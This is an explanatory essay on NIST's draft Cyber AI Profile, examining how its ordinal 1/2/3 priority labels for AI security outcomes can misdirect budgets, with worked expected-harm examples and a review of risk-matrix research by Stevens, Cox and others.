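# How ordinal priority labels for AI safety controls can misdirect mitigation effort

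## Controls, priority labels and the decision they are meant to guide

Organisations that build or use AI systems rarely have the money or staff to put every possible safeguard in place at once. Suppose a company's security team has a list of several dozen safeguards, each labelled priority 1, 2 or 3, and a budget that covers perhaps a third of them. The team could start with the 1s and work down the list until the money runs out. Whether that is a good way to spend the money depends on what the labels mean.

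The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that writes voluntary security guidance, published such a list in draft in December 2025. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) proposes a priority of 1, 2 or 3 for each of 106 security outcomes, separately for three purposes: protecting AI systems (Secure), using AI for defence (Defend) and resisting attackers who use AI (Thwart). It covers only cybersecurity, so it leaves out other AI safety problems, such as a chatbot giving an ordinary user dangerous medical advice when no attacker is involved.

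### Controls, risk and tail risk

A control, or safeguard, is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. One example is giving every AI system its own traceable credentials, a login identity that it shares with no other software. Suppose an AI agent (a program that uses a model to take actions, such as editing files) starts deleting customer records overnight. With separate credentials, the team can see which agent is responsible and revoke its access while the others keep running. This shortens the incident, although it doesn't prevent the first deletion.

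Risk, in the sense that matters for a budget, is expected harm. For each thing that could go wrong, multiply its probability over some period by the harm it would do, then add up the results:

R = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

For events that happen repeatedly, frequency replaces probability. Krisper (2021) retells an example about fuel leaks in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. A one-ounce leak that happens five times an hour releases 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week. This is about five times the risk of a ten-pound leak that happens once a week, although each one-ounce spill is trivial.

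The same calculation works for an AI system if someone can estimate the inputs. Suppose a customer-service chatbot has a 20 per cent chance of exposing client records in a given year, and an exposure would do $500,000 of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. A control that halves either the chance of exposure or the damage lowers the expected harm by $50,000 a year. Krisper notes that many rating methods have no separate factor for control because assessors can express its effect as a lower probability or a lower impact.

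A rare outcome can be so severe that it makes up much of the total expected harm. This is called a tail risk. For example, an AI developer might suffer ten small leaks of user data a year, at $20,000 each, and also face a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that someone steals the weights of its strongest model, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model without the developer's safeguards. If that theft would cause $1 billion in harm, the leaks contribute $200,000 a year to expected harm and the theft contributes $1 million, five-sixths of the total. Yet the developer would probably go for decades without a theft, and its incident log would contain only leaks. The one-in-a-thousand figure is also a guess. If the chance were one in ten thousand, the theft would account for only a third of the total.

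Priority labels sort controls or security outcomes into a few ordered categories to show which should come first. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), slides for a public discussion of the draft profile, gives the outcome that covers traceable credentials for AI systems a priority of 1 under Secure, 2 under Defend and 1 under Thwart.

### What the numbers 1, 2 and 3 can mean

Expected harm and priority labels are both expressed as numbers, but on different kinds of scale. The standard account of the difference comes from psychology, in Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had argued for seven years over whether human sensation could be measured, and Stevens held that the real dispute was over the word "measurement". He defined it broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events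 according to rules, and classified scales by which changes to the numerals leave the scale intact.

| Scale | Changes that leave the scale intact | Stevens's example | Comparisons the scale supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any relabelling that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Greater or less |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a positive | Centigrade and Fahrenheit temperature | Greater or less; equal differences |
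| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a positive | Length, weight | Greater or less; equal differences; equal ratios |

Below these he put the nominal scale, where a numeral is only a name, like the number on a football shirt. Expected harm in dollars is on a ratio scale because it has a true zero, and "twice as much harm" remains true after a conversion to euros. Temperature in Celsius has no true zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, but the gap between 10 and 20 equals the gap between 20 and 30. A priority label is ordinal, which means its levels have an order but the distances and ratios between them have no meaning.

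A statement about ordinal labels is meaningful only if it stays true, or stays false, under every relabelling that keeps the order. If two sets of numerals describe the same facts equally well, nothing of substance should depend on which set a person picked. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives the example of length, for which inches and centimetres are equally legitimate. Stevens wanted researchers to use only statistics that do not change when they switch between legitimate representations.

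The statement "this control ranks above that one" passes the test, as does a count of the controls with the top label. The statements "a 1 matters three times as much as a 3" and "two 2s are worth one 1" fail.

Averaging the labels also fails, because the result depends on which numerals stand for the levels. A team that wants a single ranking might average each outcome's labels across the three purposes. In the draft profile, Megas and colleagues gave 1, 1 and 3 to the outcome that the organisation understands and communicates which of its services outsiders depend on. They gave 2, 2 and 1 to the outcome that it sets and maintains statements of how much risk it will accept. Both outcomes average about 1.67. If the levels were numbered 1, 2 and 10 instead of 1, 2 and 3, their order would be the same, but the first outcome would average 4 and the second would still average about 1.67.

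| Outcome | Labels (Secure, Defend, Thwart) | Mean using 1, 2, 3 | Mean using 1, 2, 10 | Median, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services that outsiders depend on | 1, 1, 3 | 1.67 | 4.00 | 1 |
| Statements of acceptable risk | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2 |

The two outcomes tie with the original numerals. With the new ones, the statements of acceptable risk come out far ahead, although nobody has learned anything new about either outcome. The median, the middle of the three values, puts the other outcome first under both numberings. This ranking doesn't change because any relabelling that keeps the order leaves the middle item in the middle. The median is therefore a legitimate summary of the labels, but it is not a good guide to spending because it ignores how badly an outcome scores on its weakest purpose.

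Stevens was relaxed about how strictly to apply the test. He conceded that psychologists routinely took means of ordinal data and often got fruitful results, and he thought a ban would serve no good purpose. He warned only that such a mean is in error to the extent that the gaps between successive levels are unequal. Some statisticians reject the whole approach. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who rely on Stevens's categories have never dealt with the classical criticisms and ignore decades of progress in data analysis.

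A security team does not need to settle the dispute over whether averaging should be allowed. Either way, averaging 1, 2 and 3 assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. That may be roughly right, but it cannot be inferred from the labels alone. The team needs other evidence, such as incident data or an expert's estimate.

### Three questions behind one label

Ranking controls still helps a team decide what to do next, but there is more than one sensible way to rank them. A manager who sees a 1 beside a control may draw any of three separate conclusions: that it removes a great deal of risk, that it is urgent, or that it must exist before the team can build other things that depend on it.

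NIST has given its priority labels different meanings. In a draft appendix to an older catalogue of security controls, it used the codes P1, P2 and P3 only to set the order of work, with P1 controls implemented first, P2 next and P3 last. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for the same public discussion as the slides, NIST explained that the label for the AI profile should show how important an outcome is and also help organisations decide which outcomes to address sooner. NIST now prefers to drop the labels, and one reason it gave was the danger of "conflating urgency with prioritization".

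One alternative was a fourth level for work that should come before everything else, which NIST likened to prerequisites. On the slide illustrating this option, the credentials outcome changes from a 1 to a 4 under Secure, where the 4 apparently stands for the new "address first" level. Anyone who sorted that column from 1 upwards, as under the old scheme, would put the credentials outcome last.

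A small example shows how far the answers can diverge. All its figures are invented. Suppose a company runs several AI agents internally and will open a public chatbot next week. Its security team is weighing up these controls:

- **Traceable credentials for each agent.** They cost $40,000 and on their own lower expected harm over the coming year by $10,000.
- **A monitor that cuts off an agent when it behaves abnormally.** It costs $60,000 and lowers expected harm by a further $300,000, but only once the credentials exist, because without them the monitor cannot tell one agent from another.
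- **An input filter for the chatbot.** It costs $60,000 and lowers expected harm by $50,000. All of that benefit falls in the first month, before the chatbot's supplier ships its own fix.

The monitor reduces risk the most. The filter is the most urgent because it is worthless if it arrives late. The credentials must come before the monitor, although they achieve the least on their own. A reviewer could justify a priority label of 1 for any of these controls, but a colleague who assumed the label was given for a different reason would draw the wrong conclusion from it, even though the label was correct.

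### When effort is misdirected

Suppose this team has $100,000. It cannot buy both the monitor and the filter, which together cost $120,000. If it treats the labels as a measure of urgency, it buys the filter, spends the remaining $40,000 on the credentials, and lowers expected harm by $60,000. Buying the credentials and the monitor instead would also cost $100,000 but would lower expected harm by $310,000.

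That comparison is what "misdirected effort" means: spending for which another affordable plan of the same cost would have reduced risk more. Write R(S) for the expected harm that remains after the team carries out plan S. The spending on S is misdirected if there is some other plan S′ that the team could actually have carried out, with

cost(S′) = cost(S) and R(S′) < R(S).

To show that effort was misdirected, a critic therefore has to identify a better plan. That plan has to be feasible as well as affordable. If the monitor took eighteen months to build, it would prevent nothing in the coming year, and buying the filter would not have been a mistake when judged over that year. The critic also has to compare the two plans using the same estimates of probability and harm, based on what the team could have known when it chose.

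A breach does not prove that effort was misdirected, because even the best plan the team could carry out with its resources leaves some risk of one. A year without a breach does not rule out misdirection either, especially where a tail risk makes up most of the expected harm. To show misdirection, a critic who points to a valuable control that the team skipped must also say what the team should have given up to make room for it.

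A priority label misdirected a team's spending only if the team would have chosen a better plan without the label or with some other form of guidance. A team may choose a poor plan for other reasons, such as a supplier's discount or its engineers' wish to build something interesting.

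## The High, Moderate and Foundational labels in NIST's draft AI profile

The draft profile takes its outcomes from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a guide to managing security risk in any organisation. The framework divides security work into six Functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover), then into 22 Categories and 106 Subcategories. Each Subcategory is one desired outcome, such as containing an incident. The draft gives each Subcategory one label in each of three Focus Areas (Secure, Defend and Thwart), which makes 318 labels in all.

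Each label sits in a table cell with a few lines of advice about AI. A separate column holds advice that applies to more than one Focus Area, with references to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. A Subcategory is usually much broader than a control. The draft lists 14 controls for the Subcategory on managing an organisation's identities and credentials. A team that sees a 1 there learns that the group matters, but not which of the 14 controls to start with. NIST's older P1, P2 and P3 codes each applied to a single control.

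### What the levels mean

| Level | Name | Definition in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Most critical to the challenges of the Focus Area; usually the most immediate work, given available resources |
| 2 | Moderate | The next priority after the High outcomes |
| 3 | Foundational | Generally important to the Focus Area, but perhaps less urgent than the higher levels |

These definitions describe more than one quantity. Level 1 combines criticality with timing, level 2 gives only the order of work, and level 3 combines importance with urgency. In the same passage, Megas and colleagues add that the priorities suggest which capabilities will have "the greatest impact" on AI-related challenges, which is a claim about effect size.

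NIST describes assigning the levels as "a subjective exercise" that draws on expert judgement and observations in the field. It cautions that the levels do not reflect how difficult an outcome is to achieve, and that an organisation may need to raise or lower them to suit its own environment and risk tolerance. "Foundational" does not mean low priority, because organisations should consider every outcome.

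The last caution is hard to reconcile with the scale. The third of three levels ranks last whatever its name, but the name "Foundational" suggests that it comes first, since builders lay foundations first. Someone who saw only that word in a spreadsheet could reasonably start with the items labeled that way.

Organisations can still use the labels to divide up money. In an appendix to the draft, NIST suggests using the profile to help allocate budget and staff, and it allows organisations to address only the level 1 outcomes first. A team that does so is following the guidance, although it will have to find cost information elsewhere. Organisations may also take one Focus Area at a time, change the proposed priorities or adopt a different scheme.

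The same labels apply to a very wide audience. Megas and colleagues deliberately leave "AI" undefined, and their examples range from chatbots and search engines to scheduling software. A restaurant that forecasts demand and a power company that balances grid loads would both start from the same 318 labels. Because the profile covers only cybersecurity, neither could use them to weigh security against other AI safety work.

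### Where the 318 labels fall

Counting the labels in the draft's tables gives these totals:

| Focus Area | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 23 | 33 | 50 |
| Defend | 28 | 43 | 35 |
| Thwart | 24 | 44 | 38 |
| All three | 75 | 120 | 123 |

A company that only wants to secure its AI systems can start with 23 of the 106 outcomes, just over a fifth. The labels help a company less if it takes on all three Focus Areas at once, because 48 outcomes have a 1 in at least one column. That is still a long list for a small team, and it is unranked.

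Six outcomes have a 1 in every column: finding vulnerabilities, identifying threats, estimating the likelihood and impact of attacks, general staff training, keeping logs, and working out the root cause of an incident. All but the training produce information, which reduces harm only if somebody acts on it.

The six Functions get very different shares of the top label:

| Function | Labels | Level 1 | Share at level 1 |
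|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 93 | 17 | 18% |
| Identify | 63 | 17 | 27% |
| Protect | 66 | 23 | 35% |
| Detect | 33 | 9 | 27% |
| Respond | 39 | 8 | 21% |
| Recover | 24 | 1 | 4% |

A team that worked only on the 1s would do a good deal to prevent and detect attacks but almost nothing under Recover. Backups fall under Protect, but they aren't rated 1 there either. Keeping protected, tested backups is a 2 under Secure and a 3 elsewhere. Yet Megas and colleagues note that in the most complicated cases, recovery may mean completely retraining a model. If a company's model took months to train, a clean, tested copy could easily be more useful than several of the level 1 outcomes.

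The labels may be right despite their uneven spread. Prevention may deserve most of the early spending, and an organisation may already have good recovery plans. But the draft gives no estimates of harm that would let a reader check them.

### One outcome with different labels

The priority labels differ between Focus Areas for 76 of the 106 outcomes, and 24 outcomes have both a 1 and a 3. Some differences make sense because the Focus Areas have different aims. But they are difficult for an organisation to apply, because it usually has one budget and what it buys may serve more than one aim.

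Outcome GV.OC-03 is that an organisation understands and manages its legal, regulatory and contractual requirements. It has a 3 under Secure, a 1 under Defend and a 3 under Thwart. According to the Secure cell, the law on privacy, copyright and AI training is still developing. The Thwart cell has no AI-specific advice. Under Defend, AI defence tools must handle logs and sensitive data lawfully, and AI audits must demonstrate compliance. The Defend cell also describes ways to use AI for compliance work, such as summarising legal requirements or spotting breaches of the rules in real time.

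These labels are hard to read as a measure of legal risk. A company that trains a model on customer records and copyrighted text probably takes on more legal risk from the training than from using an AI tool to scan its own logs. The training data comes under Secure, where the label is 3.

The 1 under Defend may instead reflect how useful AI could be for compliance. NIST explained in its essay for the April 2026 discussion that only considerations, meaning the points an organisation has to attend to, should affect a priority, and that opportunities to use AI should not. At least one label is hard to reconcile with that rule. The single 1 under Recover is in the Defend column, for the outcome of choosing and prioritising recovery actions. The only consideration in that cell is that standard practices apply, while the opportunity is that AI can calculate which systems to restore first.

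The outcome for identities and credentials (PR.AA-01) is labelled 1 under Secure, 2 under Defend and 1 under Thwart. The two 1s were given for different reasons. Under Secure, the practice has to change because AI systems may need their own accounts so that their actions can be traced. Under Thwart, AI makes it easier for attackers to get hold of credentials, but the practice stays the same. The 2 under Defend covers credentials for the organisation's own AI defence agents.

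One identity system could serve all three purposes, and the company would pay for most of it once, so a manager could sensibly use the highest label, 1, and ignore the 2. Doing the same for the legal outcome would be a mistake. Its 1 applies to AI tools for defence and compliance, and a review of training data is a separate project. Using the highest label would raise the priority of that review because of an argument about the tools.

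The written rationales cannot explain some of the labels. Under Thwart, managing credentials has a 1 and binding identities to credentials has a 2, but the rationale is the same word for word. The advice on backing up AI models and training data is identical under Secure and Defend, but one column has a 2 and the other a 3. There may have been good reasons for these choices, but a reader who wants to adapt the labels to a different organisation has no way to learn what they were.

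### What a 3 usually means

Many cells contain the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Megas and colleagues use it where they found no considerations unique to AI and where an organisation's existing security programme is sufficient. If the levels measured how much risk an outcome removes, the phrase should turn up at every level, since plenty of old-fashioned security work removes a great deal of risk. It is heavily concentrated at level 3:

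| Label | Cells | Cells with the phrase | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 13 | 17% |
| 2 | 120 | 37 | 31% |
| 3 | 123 | 100 | 81% |

The phrase stands alone, with no reason or pointer to other advice, in 105 cells, and 97 of those have a 3. This high share is to be expected, because the draft's template calls for a rationale at levels 1 and 2, so a cell without one should have a 3.

The cells without the phrase are better evidence. The Secure and Thwart columns have 82 of these, and only three contain a 3. When the drafters had something specific to say about AI in those two columns, they nearly always gave the outcome a 1 or a 2. So a 3 there mostly means that AI does not change the work, not that the work is unimportant. The outcomes with a 3 under Secure include authenticating users and services, keeping software up to date and protecting data as it moves across a network. A company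 that let anyone reach its model's administrative controls without logging in would have a serious problem, even though the remedy is familiar.

The pattern has exceptions. Protecting stored data has a 1 under Secure even though the cell says standard practices apply. According to the general advice, the concerns are of the utmost importance to AI, but the protective measures are the same as for other software. Protecting data in transit has a 3 in all three columns, although the draft lists the same AI-specific concerns for it. The two outcomes may well differ in risk, but the draft doesn't say how.

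Under Thwart, another 35 cells combine the phrase with a 1 or a 2, usually because AI makes attacks faster, cheaper or more numerous. Handling reports of software vulnerabilities, for instance, gets a 1 because attackers with AI can exploit weaknesses quickly and at scale. Together, the Secure and Thwart labels seem to reflect how much AI changes either the defence or the threat. This is closer to risk than novelty alone would be, since blocking a threat becomes more valuable as the threat grows, but it leaves out how large the risk already was.

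The control that addresses the largest increase in harm from AI may not be the one that prevents the most harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI-enabled attacks raise a company's expected annual harm from data loss from $1 million to $1.05 million, and from fraud by fake voices from $10,000 to $200,000. Under Thwart, backups have a 3 and staff training has a 1, which fits the increases of $50,000 for data loss and $190,000 for fraud. But if the company has no backups, and each control would halve the harm it addresses, backups would prevent $525,000 of harm a year and training only $100,000.

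A reasonable defence of the labels is that the profile assumes an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and adds what AI changes. If the company in the example already had backups that prevented 95 per cent of the data loss, only $52,500 of that harm would remain. Halving the remainder would save about $26,000, and training would be the better purchase. The labels under Secure and Thwart are therefore most useful to organisations that have already done the standard cybersecurity work.

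Many organisations have not finished building the underlying security programme. According to NIST, participants at a January 2026 workshop on the draft emphasised the need for resources for smaller organisations and for those overwhelmed by adopting AI while maintaining their ordinary security. These organisations are the most likely to want a ready-made ranking, and probably the least likely to have a complete programme in place.

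Defend does not fit the explanation. Of its 35 outcomes at level 3, 20 have AI-specific considerations. One is incident containment, for which the draft advises being ready to quickly disable a compromised AI agent's autonomy or privileges. This is new work and could matter a great deal in an emergency. The same outcome is at level 2 under Secure, because AI-triggered incidents can move faster than people can respond. The draft gives no rule explaining why it is at level 3 under Defend.

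### The comments and NIST's four options

Public comment on the draft ran from mid-December 2025 to the end of January 2026. Together with the workshop, it produced more than 1,400 comments on the whole profile. NIST concluded that the labels needed further clarification before organisations could use them. Commenters wanted better terms, clearer definitions, an extra level, and an explanation of how the drafters had set the priorities. They also asked what it meant when one outcome had different labels in different Focus Areas.

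In April 2026 NIST put four options to its community of interest, a group of outside professionals who advise on the project:

1. Keep three levels, refine the definitions and apply them consistently.
2. Add a fourth level for work that should come before everything else.
3. Replace the priorities with a scale of how far AI-specific considerations differ from traditional ones: minimal, significant or substantial.
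4. Remove the priorities and keep the written advice. This was NIST's preference.

Applying one set of definitions consistently, as in the first two options, would resolve cases where the same reason has two different labels. It would not show how much risk each outcome removes unless the new definitions required an estimate of this.

The third option would have described more accurately much of what the labels already show. A reader who saw "minimal" would know that AI had changed little, and would be less likely to conclude that the control was unimportant. But readers could no longer use the scale to decide what to do first. The scale might also have been hard to apply. On the slide illustrating this option, NIST rated managing credentials "minimal" under Secure, where the advice is that AI systems may need their own identities, and "substantial" under Thwart, where the advice is that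 standard practices apply. Given the stated meaning of the scale, the two ratings look reversed, though NIST may have meant the slide only to show the layout.

NIST preferred to remove the labels for several reasons, the most general being that the right order of work depends on the organisation. Hospitals, shops and operators of critical infrastructure use AI differently and answer to different regulators. NIST argued that rankings can work well in a profile for one sector but are harder to get right for a technology used across sectors. It pointed to two existing technology profiles that give advice without priorities, one for positioning, navigation and timing services and one for hybrid satellite networks.

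Another worry was that profiles could conflict. Suppose a hospital uses the AI profile alongside a healthcare profile, and an outcome has the highest priority in one and the lowest in the other. The hospital has to settle the disagreement before it can use either profile. If a second hospital settled it differently, the two would lose some of the common language that profiles are supposed to provide.

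The reason most relevant to misdirected effort is that the labels could affect budgets. Organisations may use the profile to justify spending, and NIST warned that the lowest label could make it harder to get funding for an outcome that is critical to a particular organisation. For example, a security manager might ask for money to authenticate every service that connects to the company's AI system, and a finance director might refuse because NIST gave authentication a 3 under Secure. The manager could cite the draft's caution that priorities vary between organisations, but the request would still conflict with a government agency's rating.

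This is plausible, though NIST offered it as a possibility and cited no request that had failed for this reason. The same authority can also help a manager who wants funding to log what AI agents do, since the manager could show the finance director a 1 in all three columns. Whether labels improve or worsen budgets overall depends on how often they match what organisations need, which nobody in the discussion had measured.

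NIST also proposed to replace the phrase about standard practices. Commenters had found it ambiguous, since "standard" means different things in different organisations and may include legal requirements in regulated industries. Some thought it hid real differences, such as the risk that someone extracts a model's weights. NIST replied that AI often does not materially change the practice, and that encrypting stored model weights, for example, is no different from encrypting other stored data. Its preferred wording was "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified", which is clumsier but avoids the word "standard". The new phrase would still offer the same assurance as the old one, because NIST's preferred definition of it states that an organisation's existing security programme is sufficient for AI systems, within the context of acceptable risk.

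If the labels are removed and the new wording replaces the old phrase, the old ranking may partly survive, because a hurried reader could skip every cell that contains the new wording. Under Secure, that reader would skip 47 of the 50 outcomes that now have a 3.

### The case for keeping labels

NIST accepted that priorities can help organisations decide what to address first when resources are limited. The main themes it reported from the comments were requests to fix or explain the scheme, which suggests that many people wanted a ranking they could understand. Removal was not a main theme, though some commenters may have asked for it.

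Without labels, organisations still have to decide what to do first. A large bank can have analysts compare the advice in every cell with the bank's own systems, but a company with one security officer may begin with whatever is familiar or whatever a supplier is selling. Rough labels could easily do better than that. Removing them improves spending only if what replaces them leads to better plans, and NIST's essay offers no evidence on whether it does. NIST argues that the written rationales, considerations and references will help organisations prioritise, which is probably true for those with time to read them.

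A second NIST project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, avoids a universal ranking in a different way. It will adapt the SP 800-53 catalogue to particular uses of AI. NIST said in April 2026 that the overlays' developers first define a use case and carry out an example risk assessment. They then look for risks that existing controls don't cover, and select and adjust controls to address them. NIST planned separate volumes for predictive AI, generative AI, AI development, and agents, with work running into early 2027.

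Starting from a use case accounts for much of the variation that a single label cannot reflect. A company that runs an internal forecasting model could start from a different list than one whose agents can execute code. But the method assumes that an organisation already has a security programme with an explicit risk tolerance, knows the catalogue, has put controls in place and has a process for assessing them. An overstretched team may have none of these, and for such a team a list of 1s is easier to use, despite its faults.

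### How the labels go out of date

NIST's other main objection was that AI changes quickly, so today's priorities may soon be normal business practice. According to NIST, participants at the January workshop had made a similar point about the profile in general, asking it to avoid guidelines so specific that they would stop being useful as the technology changed.

Labels that reflect what AI has changed are especially likely to shift as practices become standard. Suppose that within a few years most software gives each AI agent its own credentials by default. Under the draft's usual pattern, the label for this control would then tend to move from 1 towards 3, even though the control would be as effective as before. A company still running older software, with one shared login for all its agents, would need the control just as much but would now see it at the bottom of the list.

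The right label for a control can also change as threats change. The priorities under Thwart rest partly on judgements about what attackers can do with AI, and Megas and colleagues describe agents that are increasingly able to run scanners, password crackers and other attack tools on their own. A control correctly rated 2 against the attackers of late 2025 may need a 1 against later ones. The draft has no expiry dates on individual labels and no schedule for reviewing them.

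Revision has been slow compared with the changes it is meant to follow. In mid-November 2026, eleven months after the draft appeared, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and offered only the 2025 draft with its three levels, although NIST had said in April that it would rather drop the levels. The page uses "SI", short for "Super Intelligence", to mean AI in general, including ordinary generative tools.

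NIST could avoid outdated labels by removing them, or by dating them and publishing updates separately from the main text. NIST reported that workshop participants had already asked for a filterable workbook and a machine-readable version. Either would make it easier to replace the priorities without reissuing the whole document. Someone would still have to revisit 318 judgements each time and explain the changes to organisations that had based their budgets on the previous labels.

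## What is lost when risks are sorted into a few categories

Even if NIST had correctly estimated the harm behind each of its 318 labels, sorting the estimates into three levels would discard information, because a reader who sees two 1s cannot tell which matters more. Researchers have studied this loss most closely in the risk matrix, a table that turns a likelihood category and a severity category into a risk rating. Their evidence comes from fields outside AI, including oil drilling, blood transfusion and car manufacturing. It also concerns ratings of risks, whereas NIST labels security outcomes, so only some of it applies to priority labels.

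### How a matrix produces a rating

To use a risk matrix, a team lists what could go wrong. Experts then choose a likelihood category and a severity category for each item, and the cell where the two meet gives the rating. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army example in which each cell's score is 0.4 times the likelihood score plus 0.6 times the severity score.

| Likelihood | Negligible (1) | Marginal (2) | Serious (3) | Catastrophic (4) |
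|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (5) | 2.6 yellow | 3.2 orange | 3.8 red | 4.4 red |
| Highly likely (4) | 2.2 green | 2.8 yellow | 3.4 orange | 4.0 red |
| Likely (3) | 1.8 green | 2.4 yellow | 3.0 orange | 3.6 orange |
| Unlikely (2) | 1.4 green | 2.0 green | 2.6 yellow | 3.2 orange |
| Almost never (1) | 1.0 green | 1.6 green | 2.2 green | 2.8 yellow |

Suppose a company used this table to rate the risk that an AI agent deletes customer records, and its experts judged that risk "likely" and "serious". The score would be 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.0, which is orange. Much of the table's appeal is that nobody has to estimate a probability or a cost.

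The weights affect which risk ranks higher, though, and Wall notes that nobody explains them. Under the Army's weights, a catastrophe that almost never happens scores 2.8 and a negligible event that is highly likely scores 2.2. Swapping the weights would swap the two scores.

Some organisations multiply the two scores instead, and others colour the cells by judgement. Whatever the method, people who act on the colours assume that red cells contain larger risks than green ones.

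### What consistency requires of the colours

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, worked out when that assumption can hold. He scored likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and defined risk as their product, which is the expected harm of a single event. He then set three requirements for a matrix.

1. Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
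2. Betweenness: a risk whose likelihood and severity both rise cannot go from green to red without passing through some other colour.
3. Consistent colouring: equal risks get the same colour, at least at the extremes. A cell that contains risks as large as those in red cells, and none as small as those in green cells, must be red, and the reverse holds for green.

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 blog post for project managers, works through the consequences. Points with the same risk form a curve that slopes downwards. A risk of 0.2, for example, could be a likelihood of 1 with a severity of 0.2, or 0.5 with 0.4, or 0.2 with 1. The borders of the cells, however, are horizontal or vertical. If a red cell and a green cell shared a border, the curve through the middle of that border would run through both cells. Part of the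 green cell would then lie above the curve, where risks are larger, and part of the red cell would lie below it, which breaks weak consistency. Red and green therefore can't share a border, so a matrix that uses both needs at least three colours.

Nor can there be any red in the bottom row. Likelihoods there go down to zero, so even the cell for the most severe outcomes contains some tiny risks, smaller than many in the green corner. The same argument rules out red in the left-hand column. With all three conditions in force, the whole of the bottom row and the left-hand column must be green, and the next row and column cannot contain red. For a three-by-three matrix with three colours, only one pattern is left:

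| Likelihood | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low | Green | Green | Green |

Cox's conditions also permit only one color pattern for a four-by-four matrix, with four red cells at the top right. According to Krisper, they permit two for a five-by-five. The Army's matrix violates the conditions because it has yellow cells at both ends of the diagonal, where green is required.

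A matrix that follows the rules can still rank a larger risk below a smaller one. On the three-by-three pattern, a 30 per cent chance of the worst possible outcome has a risk of 0.30 and is green, while an event with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.4 has a risk of 0.16 and is yellow. The rules ensure that every red risk is larger than every green one, but yellow risks can overlap with either.

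This overlap helps to explain Cox's best-known figure, that typical matrices can "correctly and unambiguously" compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly selected pairs of hazards. A pair counts only if its ratings settle the order with no possibility of error, so the other 90 per cent are not necessarily ranked wrongly. If hazards are scattered evenly over the three-by-three matrix, only pairs of one green and one red hazard qualify, which is 10 pairs in 81, or 12 per cent. In another 43 per cent, the two hazards have the same colour. The remaining 44 per cent pair a yellow with a green or a red, and their colours usually give the right order but cannot guarantee it.

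### When the smaller risk gets the higher rating

Cox also argued that a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that a team would do better to toss a coin. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) restates his example, which uses a two-by-two matrix with frequency and severity each split at 0.5. A hazard is low if neither value is above 0.5, high if both are, and medium if only one is. In the example, the frequency of every hazard the team faces equals 0.75 minus its severity.

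| Severity | Frequency | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Low |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |

Every hazard with a severity between 0.25 and 0.5 is rated low, and its risk lies between 0.125 and about 0.141. Every other hazard is rated medium, with a risk below 0.125. None is rated high, because that would require two values above 0.5, which would add up to more than 0.75. So whenever two of these hazards have different ratings, the one with the smaller risk has the higher rating.

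If severities are spread evenly and the team breaks ties by tossing a coin, it will put only 28 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent if it tossed a coin for every pair. With hazards scattered evenly over the whole square, the same matrix would put about 76 per cent of pairs in the right order. Its accuracy depends on how the hazards are distributed, which the people using it may know little about.

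The reversal happens because severity and frequency have a fixed sum, so their product is largest when they are equal. As one grows at the expense of the other, the product shrinks towards zero, but the rating rises to medium because only one value needs to be above 0.5.

A negative correlation does not always cause this. If frequency equalled 1.25 minus severity, the hazards in the middle would be high and those at the ends medium, and every high risk would exceed every medium one. Cox's own example also comes out right on the three-by-three matrix above, which gives green whenever either value is low. That matrix fails on a different set of hazards:

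| Frequency | Severity | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.285 | Green |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.160 | Yellow |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | Green |

Frequency again falls as severity rises, but now the largest risks are at the extremes. To choose a suitable matrix, a team would have to know whether most of its expected harm comes from the extremes or the middle, which is much of the information it wanted from the matrix.

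Negative correlations between frequency and severity are probably common. Vatanpour and colleagues expect them in many, if not most, of the settings where people use risk matrices, because years of risk management have made the most serious hazards rarer. A team can also create this pattern when it compiles its list of risks, by leaving out events that are both rare and trivial. It has usually already dealt with anything both frequent and disastrous, so the remaining risks range from frequent and minor to rare and severe.

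For some AI harms, likelihood and severity are negatively correlated. A popular chatbot gives wrong answers every day, most of which do little harm, whereas the theft of a leading model's weights would be rare and very damaging. Developers also tend to put their strongest safeguards around the most dangerous kinds of misuse, which makes those less frequent. Within one company, however, the correlation could easily be positive. An agent with broad permissions and little testing is more likely to make a mistake than a restricted one, and its mistakes can do more damage. None of these studies measured the correlation for AI.

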